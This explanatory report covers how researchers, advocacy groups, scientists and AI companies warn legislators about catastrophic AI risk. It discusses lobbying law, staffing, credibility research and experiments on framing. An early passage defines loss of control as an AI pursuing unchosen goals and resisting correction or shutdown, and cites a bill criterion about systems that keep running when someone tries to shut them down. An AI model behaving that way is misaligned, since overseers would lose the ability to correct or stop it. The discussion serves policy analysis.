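# How Think Tanks, Advocacy Groups and Scientists Persuade Politicians about Catastrophic AI Risk

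## Who warns politicians about AI, and how the warnings reach them

Since early 2023, researchers, campaigners, well-known scientists and the companies that build AI have been warning politicians in Washington, US state capitals and the British Parliament that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. By late 2026 the subject had entered committee hearings, election campaigns and a few state laws. It is hard to establish how much of that came from the warnings and how much from events and voters' own unease about the technology.

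Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. People could misuse a capable system, for instance to design a pathogen or disable a power grid. A system could also pursue a goal its makers did not choose and resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off, which researchers call loss of control. Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, even between descriptions of a single bill, such as the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Priorities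 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives more practical criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

Experts disagree about how large the risk is, even within the AI industry, and a legislator who hears both sides has no quick way to tell who is right. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, told its sponsors that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present path.

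### The messengers

Warnings to politicians about AI come from research institutes, advocacy groups, individual scientists and AI companies. These four differ in what they produce and what they can legally do.

Most research institutes in this field are think tanks, organisations that produce research meant to inform public policy. RAND has advised the US military since the 1940s and now also studies AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in Oxford. The newer Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began publishing in September 2023, Matsakis reported, with the stated aim of reducing risks from "frontier" systems, the most capable of their day. These institutes write reports, answer officials' questions and send staff to testify.

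Researchers from the Oxford Martin School gave a briefing of this sort in Westminster in July 2026. They told MPs that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, and they brought two proposals for changing this, according to the school's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The briefing was about dependence on foreign suppliers rather than catastrophic risk. The school points out that a Commons committee published similar conclusions a day later. Institutes often present coincidences of this kind as evidence of their impact, but the committee had in all likelihood finished its report before the briefing, so the match is poor evidence of influence.

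An advocacy group is an organisation that mainly works to win support for a stated policy, whether or not it also does research. ControlAI is a clear example. It briefs British parliamentarians one at a time and asks them to back a public statement. The Center for AI Safety, based in San Francisco, does technical research and public advocacy, and has a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund says it convenes lawmakers, business leaders and security experts, and it lists American chip manufacturing and preventing malicious use of AI among its priorities. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023, covers present harms and national security as well as emerging risks.

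Think tanks and advocacy groups overlap in practice. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started in August 2023 and published research and opinion polls, as a think tank would. Matsakis found that by October it had met two dozen lawmakers and was planning to lobby formally.

Individual scientists bring a reputation that an organisation would need years to build. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind current AI. They testify, sign joint statements and give interviews. Less famous specialists have joined them, some while still working for AI companies. One of the statements that the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill gave to Cappelletti came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI.

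AI companies are unusual messengers because they are building the product they warn about. Cappelletti writes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are at odds with President Donald Trump over their calls for more government oversight. The companies publish the results of safety tests that no outsider could have run. They also employ lobbyists to shape the rules they will have to follow, so a legislator may reasonably value the test results but distrust the companies' policy advice.

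Other organisations tell the same legislators that the warnings are mistaken or focus on the wrong problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that heavy early regulation would hold back useful innovation. The AI Now Institute in New York wants stricter rules, but its researchers stress corporate power, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and they regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that people already suffer. Matsakis similarly argued in her 2023 article that lawmakers would need to hear from outside the groups whose main concern is AI displacing humans.

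### Charities and groups that may lobby

Most of the non-profits that warn politicians about AI take one of two forms under American tax law. A charity under section 501(c)(3) can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying must be "no substantial part" of its activities. A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose. It may also support candidates, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, but its donors generally get no deduction.

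Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for members of Congress, explains that lobbying covers contacting legislators about legislation and urging the public to contact them. It generally excludes testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and it may also exclude nonpartisan research and discussion of broad social issues that doesn't refer to specific legislation. A charity can therefore publish a study of how AI might help someone build a biological weapon, and explain it at a hearing by invitation, without using any of its lobbying allowance. The charity is lobbying if its director then asks senators to vote for a particular bill.

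Charities that choose a numerical test know exactly how much they may spend on lobbying without being taxed on it. The allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 of annual expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of everything above that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year can spend $400,000 of it on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million reaches the ceiling. At most a quarter of the allowance can go to appeals to the general public. According to Chung, fewer than 2% of eligible charities choose this test. The rest are subject to a vaguer standard, under which the IRS, the federal tax agency, considers all the circumstances, including the hours that staff and volunteers put in.

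These limits are a good reason for a charity such as the Center for AI Safety to keep a 501(c)(4) sister organization. Americans for Responsible Innovation is itself a 501(c)(4), so the limits don't apply to it. For July to September 2024, it declared $230,000 in lobbying expenses and named two lobbyists, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former senior counsellor in the White House budget office (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). A charity lobbying at that pace all year would need a budget of roughly $15 million to stay within the untaxed allowance.

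Organisations on every side of the argument are set up as 501(c)(4) groups. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects that such groups can keep their donors' names from the public. It names Build American AI, which promotes the industry-friendly federal rules that OpenAI and the investment firm a16z prefer. Public First Action, which favours stricter oversight, works with three political action committees and had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026); $20 million of it came from Anthropic. Some political action committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

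Companies need neither form, because they have no tax status that depends on limiting their lobbying. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million. A scientist who speaks for herself, unpaid, faces no such rules either.

### Why legislators depend on outsiders

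The same article counts 1,346 AI bills before US state legislatures in 2026, in 48 states. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, gives more than 1,500 in 45 states, so the total depends on what one counts as an AI bill. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, which tracks such bills for clients, shows that the number rose from fewer than 200 in 2023 to over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025.

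Few of these bills concern catastrophe. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws that states had enacted by 1 July. The most active topic was companion chatbots, programs that imitate a friend or partner, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. He found one state, Illinois, close to enacting a full law on the safety of frontier models. Anyone who warns a state senator about extinction competes for the senator's attention with chatbots used by children, health insurance and the electricity bills of data centres, as well as issues outside AI such as schools and roads.

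British MPs have few staff. IPSA, the body that funds their offices, calculates the budget for five full-time staff, according to *Staffing*, its guide for new members. IPSA's *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets* (2026) puts the sum for 2026–27 at £276,540 outside London and £296,080 in the London area. Outside London that is about £55,000 per person, including employer's taxes and pension. In *IPSA’s Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27* (2026), IPSA's chair, Richard Lloyd, told the Speaker's Committee for IPSA that some offices have ten or more staff, with many on part-time contracts. His chief executive added that casework, the help that MPs give constituents with their individual problems, had grown in volume and complexity since the 2024 election. The person who reads a briefing on AI may well handle casework too.

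Members of Congress employ more people, but they too lack technical knowledge. From 1972 the Office of Technology Assessment advised them on complex technologies, overseen by a board of legislators balanced between the parties. It produced about 750 reports before a Republican majority abolished it in the 1990s. A team of more than 100 people in the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken on part of its work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that this was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace the office.

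Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, described congressional aides who come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI. His foundation trains such aides, which gives him some reason to overstate their lack of expertise, but the staffing figures and the number of bills also suggest that the gap is wide. Company briefings and outside groups supply the knowledge where Congress has no experts of its own. Some offices also take a placed fellow, a specialist who works for a legislator or an agency while an outside body pays the salary.

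### From source to law

Before a warning changes anything, a source must send it through some channel, a legislator must pay attention, someone must draft a bill, and a legislature must pass it. The effort can fail at any of these steps, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

The main issue with a source is its credibility, or how far an audience believes it, which depends on how knowledgeable and honest the audience judges it to be. A listener can be more exact by using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose an MP thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and hears a warning from a group that would give it nine times in ten if the danger were real and three times in ten if it were not. The ratio is three, and the MP's estimate should rise to 25%. If the group were certain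 to give the warning either way, the ratio would be one and the estimate should not change. A costly signal is a statement that is more believable because the speaker gives up something to make it, such as a job or shares.

Funding also affects how an audience judges a source. Many early funders and staff of AI risk organisations came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. A large share of the grants came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Supporters credit these funders and staff with taking a neglected problem seriously, while critics say the many organisations express the views of one small group.

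Messengers frame the issue by choosing whether to stress national security, ethics, jobs or extinction. They may deliver the message in a private meeting, a hearing, a newspaper or an election advertisement, or through a fellow placed in government. Legislators show their attention by asking a question in the chamber, signing a statement or joining a caucus, all of which are far easier politically than a vote. Political scientists say a law also requires a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and no messenger controls when that happens. An accident can also get legislators' attention first and lead them to look for a source of information.

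### Chronology, 2023 to late 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.
- May 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI, and two weeks later he and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
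- November 2023: The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, in the month that ControlAI began its briefings in Westminster.
- July 2025: The US Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- September to December 2025: California and then New York enacted laws that require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
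- December 2025: President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome.
- June 2026: Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
- September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence.
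- November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress, and House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recorded.

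## How officials and legislators decide which sources to believe

A legislator who hears that advanced AI could kill millions of people can rarely check the claim herself, so she has to judge the person making it. She must decide whether he knows enough to judge the risk and whether he would tell her the truth even if it were inconvenient for him. A source may meet only one of these tests. The chief scientist of an AI company may understand its models better than anyone outside the company but have a financial reason to describe them favourably. A campaigner may sincerely believe his own briefing and be wrong about how the models work.

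### Knowledge and shared interests

*The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) presents a formal model of this problem that the political scientists Lupia and Mathew McCubbins developed in their 1998 book of the same title. A listener has to choose between two options, such as a bill and the existing law. A speaker, who is free to lie, tells her that the bill is better or worse. The model assigns a probability to each of three things she is unsure about: *b*, that the bill is better for her; *c*, that the speaker wants the outcome that is better for her; and *k*, that he knows which outcome that is.

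In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares the listener's interests and lies if their interests conflict. A speaker who doesn't know says whatever he thinks will get him the outcome he prefers. They prove that the listener has reason to follow the advice only if *c*, the probability that the speaker shares her interests, is above one half and *k*, the probability that he knows the answer, is above zero. Even then, the advice has to be reliable enough to outweigh what she already believed. Otherwise, a sensible listener ignores whatever the speaker says, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium.

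In this account, speakers tell the truth only when it serves them, so how honest they are by character does not matter. That is too bleak a description of people in general, but it fits the situation of a legislator who has just met a lobbyist and has no other way to judge him.

A speaker with opposing interests may still be worth hearing if lying is risky or speaking takes money or effort. In a fuller version of the model, the speaker may face a penalty for a false statement. The listener may also have some chance of learning the truth whatever the speaker says, which Lupia and McCubbins call verification. Or the speaker may have to spend money or effort to speak, so the listener can infer that the matter is worth at least that much to him.

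These safeguards are weaker for catastrophic AI risk than for most subjects. An executive who lies to a congressional committee about whether a safety test took place risks prosecution, and an investigator can look for the test records. Nobody can prosecute a witness for putting the chance of human extinction at 10%, or look up the right figure. Spending money or giving it up to influence a decision shows how much a speaker cares about the outcome, but not why. Meta's heavy spending on lobbying is good evidence that federal rules affect its profits, but poor evidence about which rules would be best. A researcher who resigns to speak gives up income, which is better evidence of sincerity, though not of being right.

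Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory coin-toss game. One participant earned a dollar for each toss she predicted correctly, and an adviser told her "heads" or "tails". Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he gained when she was right or when she was wrong. In some rounds the experimenters added a penalty for lying, a cost of speaking or a chance of verification. The model predicts that people will follow advice and profit from it when the penalty or the chance of verification is large enough. Lupia reports that participants chose competently without full information in a range of these settings.

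The two researchers also surveyed 1,464 people about spending more on prisons. A fifth of them heard only the question. The others first heard that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal television host, supported or opposed the spending. Interviewers also asked how much the host knew about the subject and how often the respondent agreed with him. Lupia concludes that these two perceptions give a source its influence, and that shared ideology works by shaping them. The experiment could randomly assign the hosts but not people's opinions of them, so this conclusion is less secure than the finding that a host's endorsement can change opinions.

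Lupia argues that legislators rely on shortcuts too, because they face far more bills than they can study, and that they decide most votes on someone else's word. Lupia calls a choice competent if the person would have made the same one with more information, so a shortcut does no harm when it leads to a source that is informed and on the listener's side. But a listener who is wrong about whose side the source is on can be deceived by relying on the same shortcut.

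Scientists who want to persuade politicians tend to think mainly about showing what they know. The Institute for Social Research's *Communicating science persuasively* reports Lupia's advice that they must also demonstrate shared interests, because a listener who thinks a scientist has different values may disbelieve him however good his credentials are. *Communicating science in politicized environments* (Lupia, 2013) adds that policymakers and the public ignore or misinterpret much of what scientists tell them. A computer scientist who wants a senator from a farming state to worry about losing control of AI may get further if he first shows that he understands her existing concerns.

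### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose the legislator has formed a view of the source. The rule for how much its warning should change her mind comes from elementary probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Say she puts the chance of some AI danger at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. An advocacy group then warns her about it. She thinks the group would issue this warning with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.90 if it were not, because the group exists to give such warnings. The ratio is about 1.06, so her estimate rises from 5% to about 5.3%.

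Next she hears the same warning from a scientist who has often dismissed such alarms. She thinks the scientist would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The first probability is six times the second, so the odds that the danger is real become 6 to 19, and her estimate rises to 24%. The scientist is less likely than the group to warn her of a real danger, but the scientist's warning raises her estimate more because a false alarm from the scientist would be much rarer.

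The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. The figures below are illustrative, and the trade association in them is as predictable as the advocacy group.

| What the legislator hears | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocacy group warns | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| The advocacy group declines to warn | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.6% |
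| The scientist warns | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 24% |
| The trade association reassures | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.7% |
| The trade association warns | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 9.5% |

Listeners learn very little when an organization that always warns, or always reassures, does so again, and much more when it departs from that habit. Some evidence suggests that people respond this way. Jacobsen's *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?* reviews a 2011 study by Chiang and Knight, which found that a newspaper's endorsement of a candidate influenced voters more when the paper usually leaned the other way.

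Lupia and McCubbins's conditions follow from the same rule. If the speaker is certain to know the answer, the likelihood ratio in their model is *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the chance of shared interests. An 80% chance gives a ratio of 4, and a 50% chance gives a ratio of 1, which makes the advice worthless. Doubt about the speaker's knowledge also lowers the ratio. If there is only an even chance that he knows, and he would warn anyway if he didn't, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and his warning raises a 5% estimate to 7.3% instead of 17%.

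Several warnings are much stronger evidence if they are independent. If a second scientist has examined the question separately and has the same record of restraint, the legislator should multiply the odds by 6 again, which takes her to about 65%. If the second scientist has only read the first one's paper and found it convincing, she should stay close to 24%. A letter with hundreds of signatures could represent anywhere from one independent opinion to hundreds, and she can't tell which from the number of names.

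The probabilities are her own guesses. A colleague who thinks the scientist wants attention and would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real can reasonably be unmoved by the same testimony. The rule makes their disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it, because neither of them can observe how the scientist would have behaved if there were no danger.

The rule also leaves out any evidence that comes with a warning. A group that always warns may still provide a test result that the legislator's staff can have checked, and that result has its own likelihood ratio. A legislator who ignored the group's report because of who wrote it would be throwing away good evidence. A legislator whose estimate stays at 5% may also decide that a 5% chance of a catastrophe is enough to act on.

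### The same research under another name

Government analysts read research from universities, think tanks and campaigners and brief ministers on it, so their opinion of a source can matter even if the minister never opens the report. *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2017) tested how far that opinion depends on the author's name. Policy analysts in the provincial government of British Columbia, Canada, read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share their income to lower their tax bill.

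The research came from academics, think tanks and research-based advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress. Analysts rated each summary on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". Half the analysts saw the true authors. The other half saw the same text with the authors switched at random by Doberstein, so any systematic difference in a summary's ratings had to come from the name attached to it.

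Doberstein gives two examples in *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, his account in Public Health Post. The first is an excerpt on the economic effects of raising British Columbia's minimum wage, written by the Fraser Institute, one of Canada's most prolific right-wing think tanks. Under the institute's name, it received the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage research. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of their choosing a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300%. The second example was written by economists at that university, and analysts rated it very highly. The odds fell by 68% when the same text appeared under the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-wing think tank.

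A rise of nearly 300% in the odds and a fall of 68% are effects of similar size, because the first multiplies the odds by almost four and the second divides them by about three. The rise would take an even chance of a higher rating to nearly 80%, and the fall would take an even chance to about 24%. Doberstein picked these cases to illustrate the result, so their effects may be larger than typical. Over the whole experiment, analysts found academic research the most credible, then think tanks, then advocacy groups.

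Doberstein repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, with a larger sample and more of the design randomised. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (Doberstein 2017) reports that analysts again preferred academic research and gave much lower ratings to sources they regarded as ideological. In all, 701 analysts in the four provinces took part, according to *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016), a conference paper that describes a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for everyone else.

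The analysts' scepticism of think tanks is defensible. A think tank that has opposed every rise in the minimum wage will probably oppose the next one whatever the evidence shows, so its latest report is very weak evidence either way. Doberstein accepts that it may be comforting that officials doubt organisations whose conclusions always seem to match their ideology. He worries more that readers will mistake think tank reports for primary research when most are fundamentally advocacy, a distinction the analysts he studied seem to have made.

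The analysts can be criticized because they had the text in front of them, yet a different name on it was enough to change their opinion. In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein complains that many officials take shortcuts and give academics "a free pass". He points out that academics also have biases, which affect the questions they choose and the results they leave unpublished. An official who relies on the name will miss a sound think tank report and accept a poor academic paper. Doberstein concludes that the analysts were prudent to consider the source but probably gave it too much weight.

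The experiment cannot show how much the analysts should have discounted a text because of who wrote it. They read short summaries, and a reader who cannot inspect the data or the method should rely more on the author than a reader with the full report. Officials often work from summaries, so the setting was realistic enough. But Doberstein measured only what analysts thought of a text. An official may consider a report barely credible and still pass it on because the minister will face questions about it that afternoon.

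If the pattern carried over to AI, it would favour university researchers, such as those at Georgetown's CSET, over a campaign such as ControlAI, even if both sent the same text. The effect on newer institutes is harder to predict. Part of the penalty in Canada was for perceived ideology, and the Fraser Institute had built its reputation over decades. An official who has never heard of an AI institute has no such reputation to hold against it, at least until she learns who funds it.

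### How voters respond to partisan research

Politicians also care about what their voters will believe, and a source's political leaning seems to influence voters more than whether it is a think tank. Jacobsen tested this in February 2017 with 1,443 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants chose between two policies in each of five areas. On the environment, for example, the choice was between a carbon tax and a biofuel standard, and on labour, between a tax credit for low earners and a minimum wage.

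A control group saw only descriptions of the policies. Everyone else also read that research had found one of the two more cost-effective. Each of them was told that the research came from a "conservative", "liberal" or "nonpartisan" organisation, and the source stayed the same for all five questions.

People who were shown no research chose the supposedly more cost-effective policy 43% of the time. Nonpartisan research raised that by 12 percentage points, to 55%. Research from the liberal organisation raised it by 6 points and research from the conservative one by 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People mostly ignored research from the other side. Liberals responded to the liberal and nonpartisan organisations, and conservatives responded about equally to the conservative and nonpartisan ones. Moderates responded the most, especially to nonpartisan research.

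Jacobsen thinks partisan think tanks add to polarisation because each one mainly persuades people who already lean its way. An organisation that wants to reach both parties therefore has a strong reason to look nonpartisan. Several of the groups that warn about AI cultivate that image, as do several of their opponents. But people in the experiment read that the source was politically neutral and had no reason to doubt it. A real organisation has to convince people that it is neutral while its rivals dispute it.

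The design also weakens the comparison between liberal and conservative sources. The research always favoured the market-based policy, which is a predictable conclusion for a conservative organisation but often a concession for a liberal one. By the arithmetic above, a concession should make the research more persuasive, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of surprise.

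Jacobsen lists other limits. The participants stated a preference seconds after reading the research, which is not how people vote. They were younger, better educated and more often white than the US population, and many regularly take surveys for money. They also knew nothing about the organisation except its leaning, whereas Doberstein's analysts saw the names of real organisations and already had opinions about them.

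### Which science each party cites

Experiments like these show how people react to a source they are given. Legislators and their staff also choose which sources to look for, and the citations in committee reports and hearings record those choices. Alexander Furnas, Dashun Wang and the political scientist Timothy LaPira examined those citations in *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (2025). They found that the parties differ systematically in the amount, content and character of the science they cite, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025).

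Ruiz-Branch reports in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science* that Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in congressional committees. Among think tanks, the difference was fivefold. The gap had widened over 25 years.

The parties cite different research partly because they want to work on different issues. Digital Journal reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee cited research on abortion, gun violence and young people's use of e-cigarettes under Democratic control, and was more likely to cite research on insurance costs, opioids and high school sports injuries under Republicans. But the two parties also cited different papers when they worked on the same issue, and sometimes drew different conclusions from the same paper. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different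 parties* (2025), Furnas describes the risk as cherry-picking. He gives the example of tariffs, on which economists largely agree but politicians with different commitments do not.

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, searched congressional documents from 1995 to 2021 and publications by 121 American think tanks for papers that both parties use. According to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science*, they found roughly 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers, and both sides cited 6.7% of those papers.

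Taken alone, that percentage exaggerates the division. The average paper had only about two citations, and a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each party. Many papers would have gone uncited by one party even if staff had ignored politics. The differences between subjects are more informative. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* reports that shared papers were more common in economics and less common on race or gender. Furnas gives the example of tax policy, where the parties have different goals but cite some of the same economists.

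In 2026, AI safety did not yet divide the parties neatly, since the FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor and the new House caucus had members from both parties. If that lasts, both parties may come to rely on the same technical papers, as they do on taxes. But if one party adopts the warnings as its own cause, the other may ignore the research behind them, however good it is.

Think tanks are the main suppliers of science-based policy knowledge to government, according to the abstract of *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), a draft paper on about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. The abstract also reports that think tanks' output has become more polarised, chiefly because left-leaning think tanks have become more insular. Documents that cite science, especially influential science, are less segregated by ideology. Citing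 good research may help a think tank reach the other side, but think tanks that already wanted a mixed readership may also be more likely to cite it.

Citations are an imperfect measure of belief. The same footnote may cite a paper that led a committee's staff to change a bill, or one they searched for after finishing the bill to support what they had written.

### Elected politicians and unfamiliar risks

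Politicians describe their habits much as Doberstein's analysts do. In interviews for *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, a study of how policymakers choose public health researchers to consult, politicians said they wanted advice that stayed within the evidence, and they were particularly wary of ideological advice. "We have enough ideology in politics," one said. A minister joked that if anyone was going to twist the research, it should be the minister.

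Some politicians were an exception. They thought their own department was partisan, so they went to think tanks with a known leaning to hear the other side. A known bias is easy to correct for. A legislator who suspects that every technical briefing comes from the AI industry may likewise want to hear from a group that always warns about AI risk, for its arguments and documents rather than its conclusion.

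People say in interviews what they would like to be true of themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. However, Doberstein's experiment studied career officials in Canadian provinces, Jacobsen's studied members of the public online, and *How Research Affects Policy* studied municipal political leaders. An email experiment with US state legislators comes closer to the subject of AI. None of the studies of source credibility described here tested elected national politicians or concerned AI or any other extreme risk.

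Results from one technology may not hold for another. *There is not one public* cites work by Besley and colleagues on whether people who think scientists are competent are also more willing to support their research. The strength of that link varied between genetic modification, nuclear energy, climate change and self-driving cars.

Sources on catastrophic AI risk are also harder to judge than sources on the minimum wage. Governments have raised minimum wages many times, so an official can compare what each institute predicted with what happened to employment, and estimate how often it raises false alarms. No one has a comparable record for human extinction, so a legislator has to judge sources by their smaller predictions, such as what the next generation of AI models would be able to do.

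The extra trust that academics get may not help a legislator much in deciding whom to believe, because prominent academics disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all been professors and shared a Turing Award, but Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI might kill humanity, while LeCun rejected the idea.

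## Stories, expert evidence and the choice of risk to stress

A scientist who has half an hour with a senator must choose how to frame the dangers of AI. She could present the same AI model as a technology that China may master first, a product that treats some citizens unfairly, a threat to jobs or a danger to everyone alive. These descriptions may all be accurate, but each will give the senator a different idea of what the problem is and who should fix it.

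In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in American AI policy. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews work by other researchers, who proposed four narratives for AI news. One is existential risk, which is not among the frames Schiff identifies. The others are immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, the belief that faster development is good for humanity.

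Frames also affect who gets the blame. Johnson and Verdicchio, whom the same review cites, warn that participants in debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans behind them. A senator who pictures a company cutting corners, rather than a machine slipping out of control, may ask for a liability law instead of an off switch.

### Stories and expert information

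Governments that want to understand AI usually seek expertise, by launching task forces or funding fellowships. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether a story would get a legislator's attention as well as expertise would. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random.

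Some emails told a story, and others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in a legislator's office clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

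Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. (The researchers' article for the London School of Economics gives the second figure as 30%.) These are relative increases, and the study's abstract gives no base rate. If, for illustration, a third of the offices received each type of email and 5% of the control group responded, there would be about 122 responses in the control group, 156 in the expert group and 163 in the story group. A gap of seven offices could easily be due to chance, so the experiment supports the claim that stories work as well as expert information, but not that they work better. Under the same assumptions, more than nine in ten of the offices that were sent a story would not have responded.

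Legislators also engaged more when their legislature had more resources. Some legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. Engagement was higher, too, in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The researchers see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. Resources and past laws were not randomly assigned, so something else about those states may explain the differences.

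The experiment measured only clicks, which are a first step towards influence. An aide may have clicked out of curiosity without telling the legislator, and an opponent of regulation may have wanted to know what the other side was saying. Clicking also carries no political risk, so it is weak evidence that a legislator would change their vote.

A story can attract attention and still lose support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. If a story about AI had the same effect, an advocate who counted clicks would think it was working. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to measure how staff briefings, cues and group deliberation changed legislators' policy positions, which is much closer to what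 an advocate needs to know than the number of clicks.

Stories have had mixed effects on the public. In a survey experiment in Spain, *Stories beat experts* found that personal stories raised support for education spending and for reducing pollution, especially among people with populist attitudes. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, written for some parents as if from their own future child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

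The climate experiment is probably the better guide to warnings about AI catastrophe, because in both cases the worst harm lies in the future and the storyteller has to invent the victim. Campaigners against facial recognition can describe what happened to Robert Williams, but those warning of extinction must use a scenario, an analogy or a smaller incident, any of which a sceptic can call fiction.

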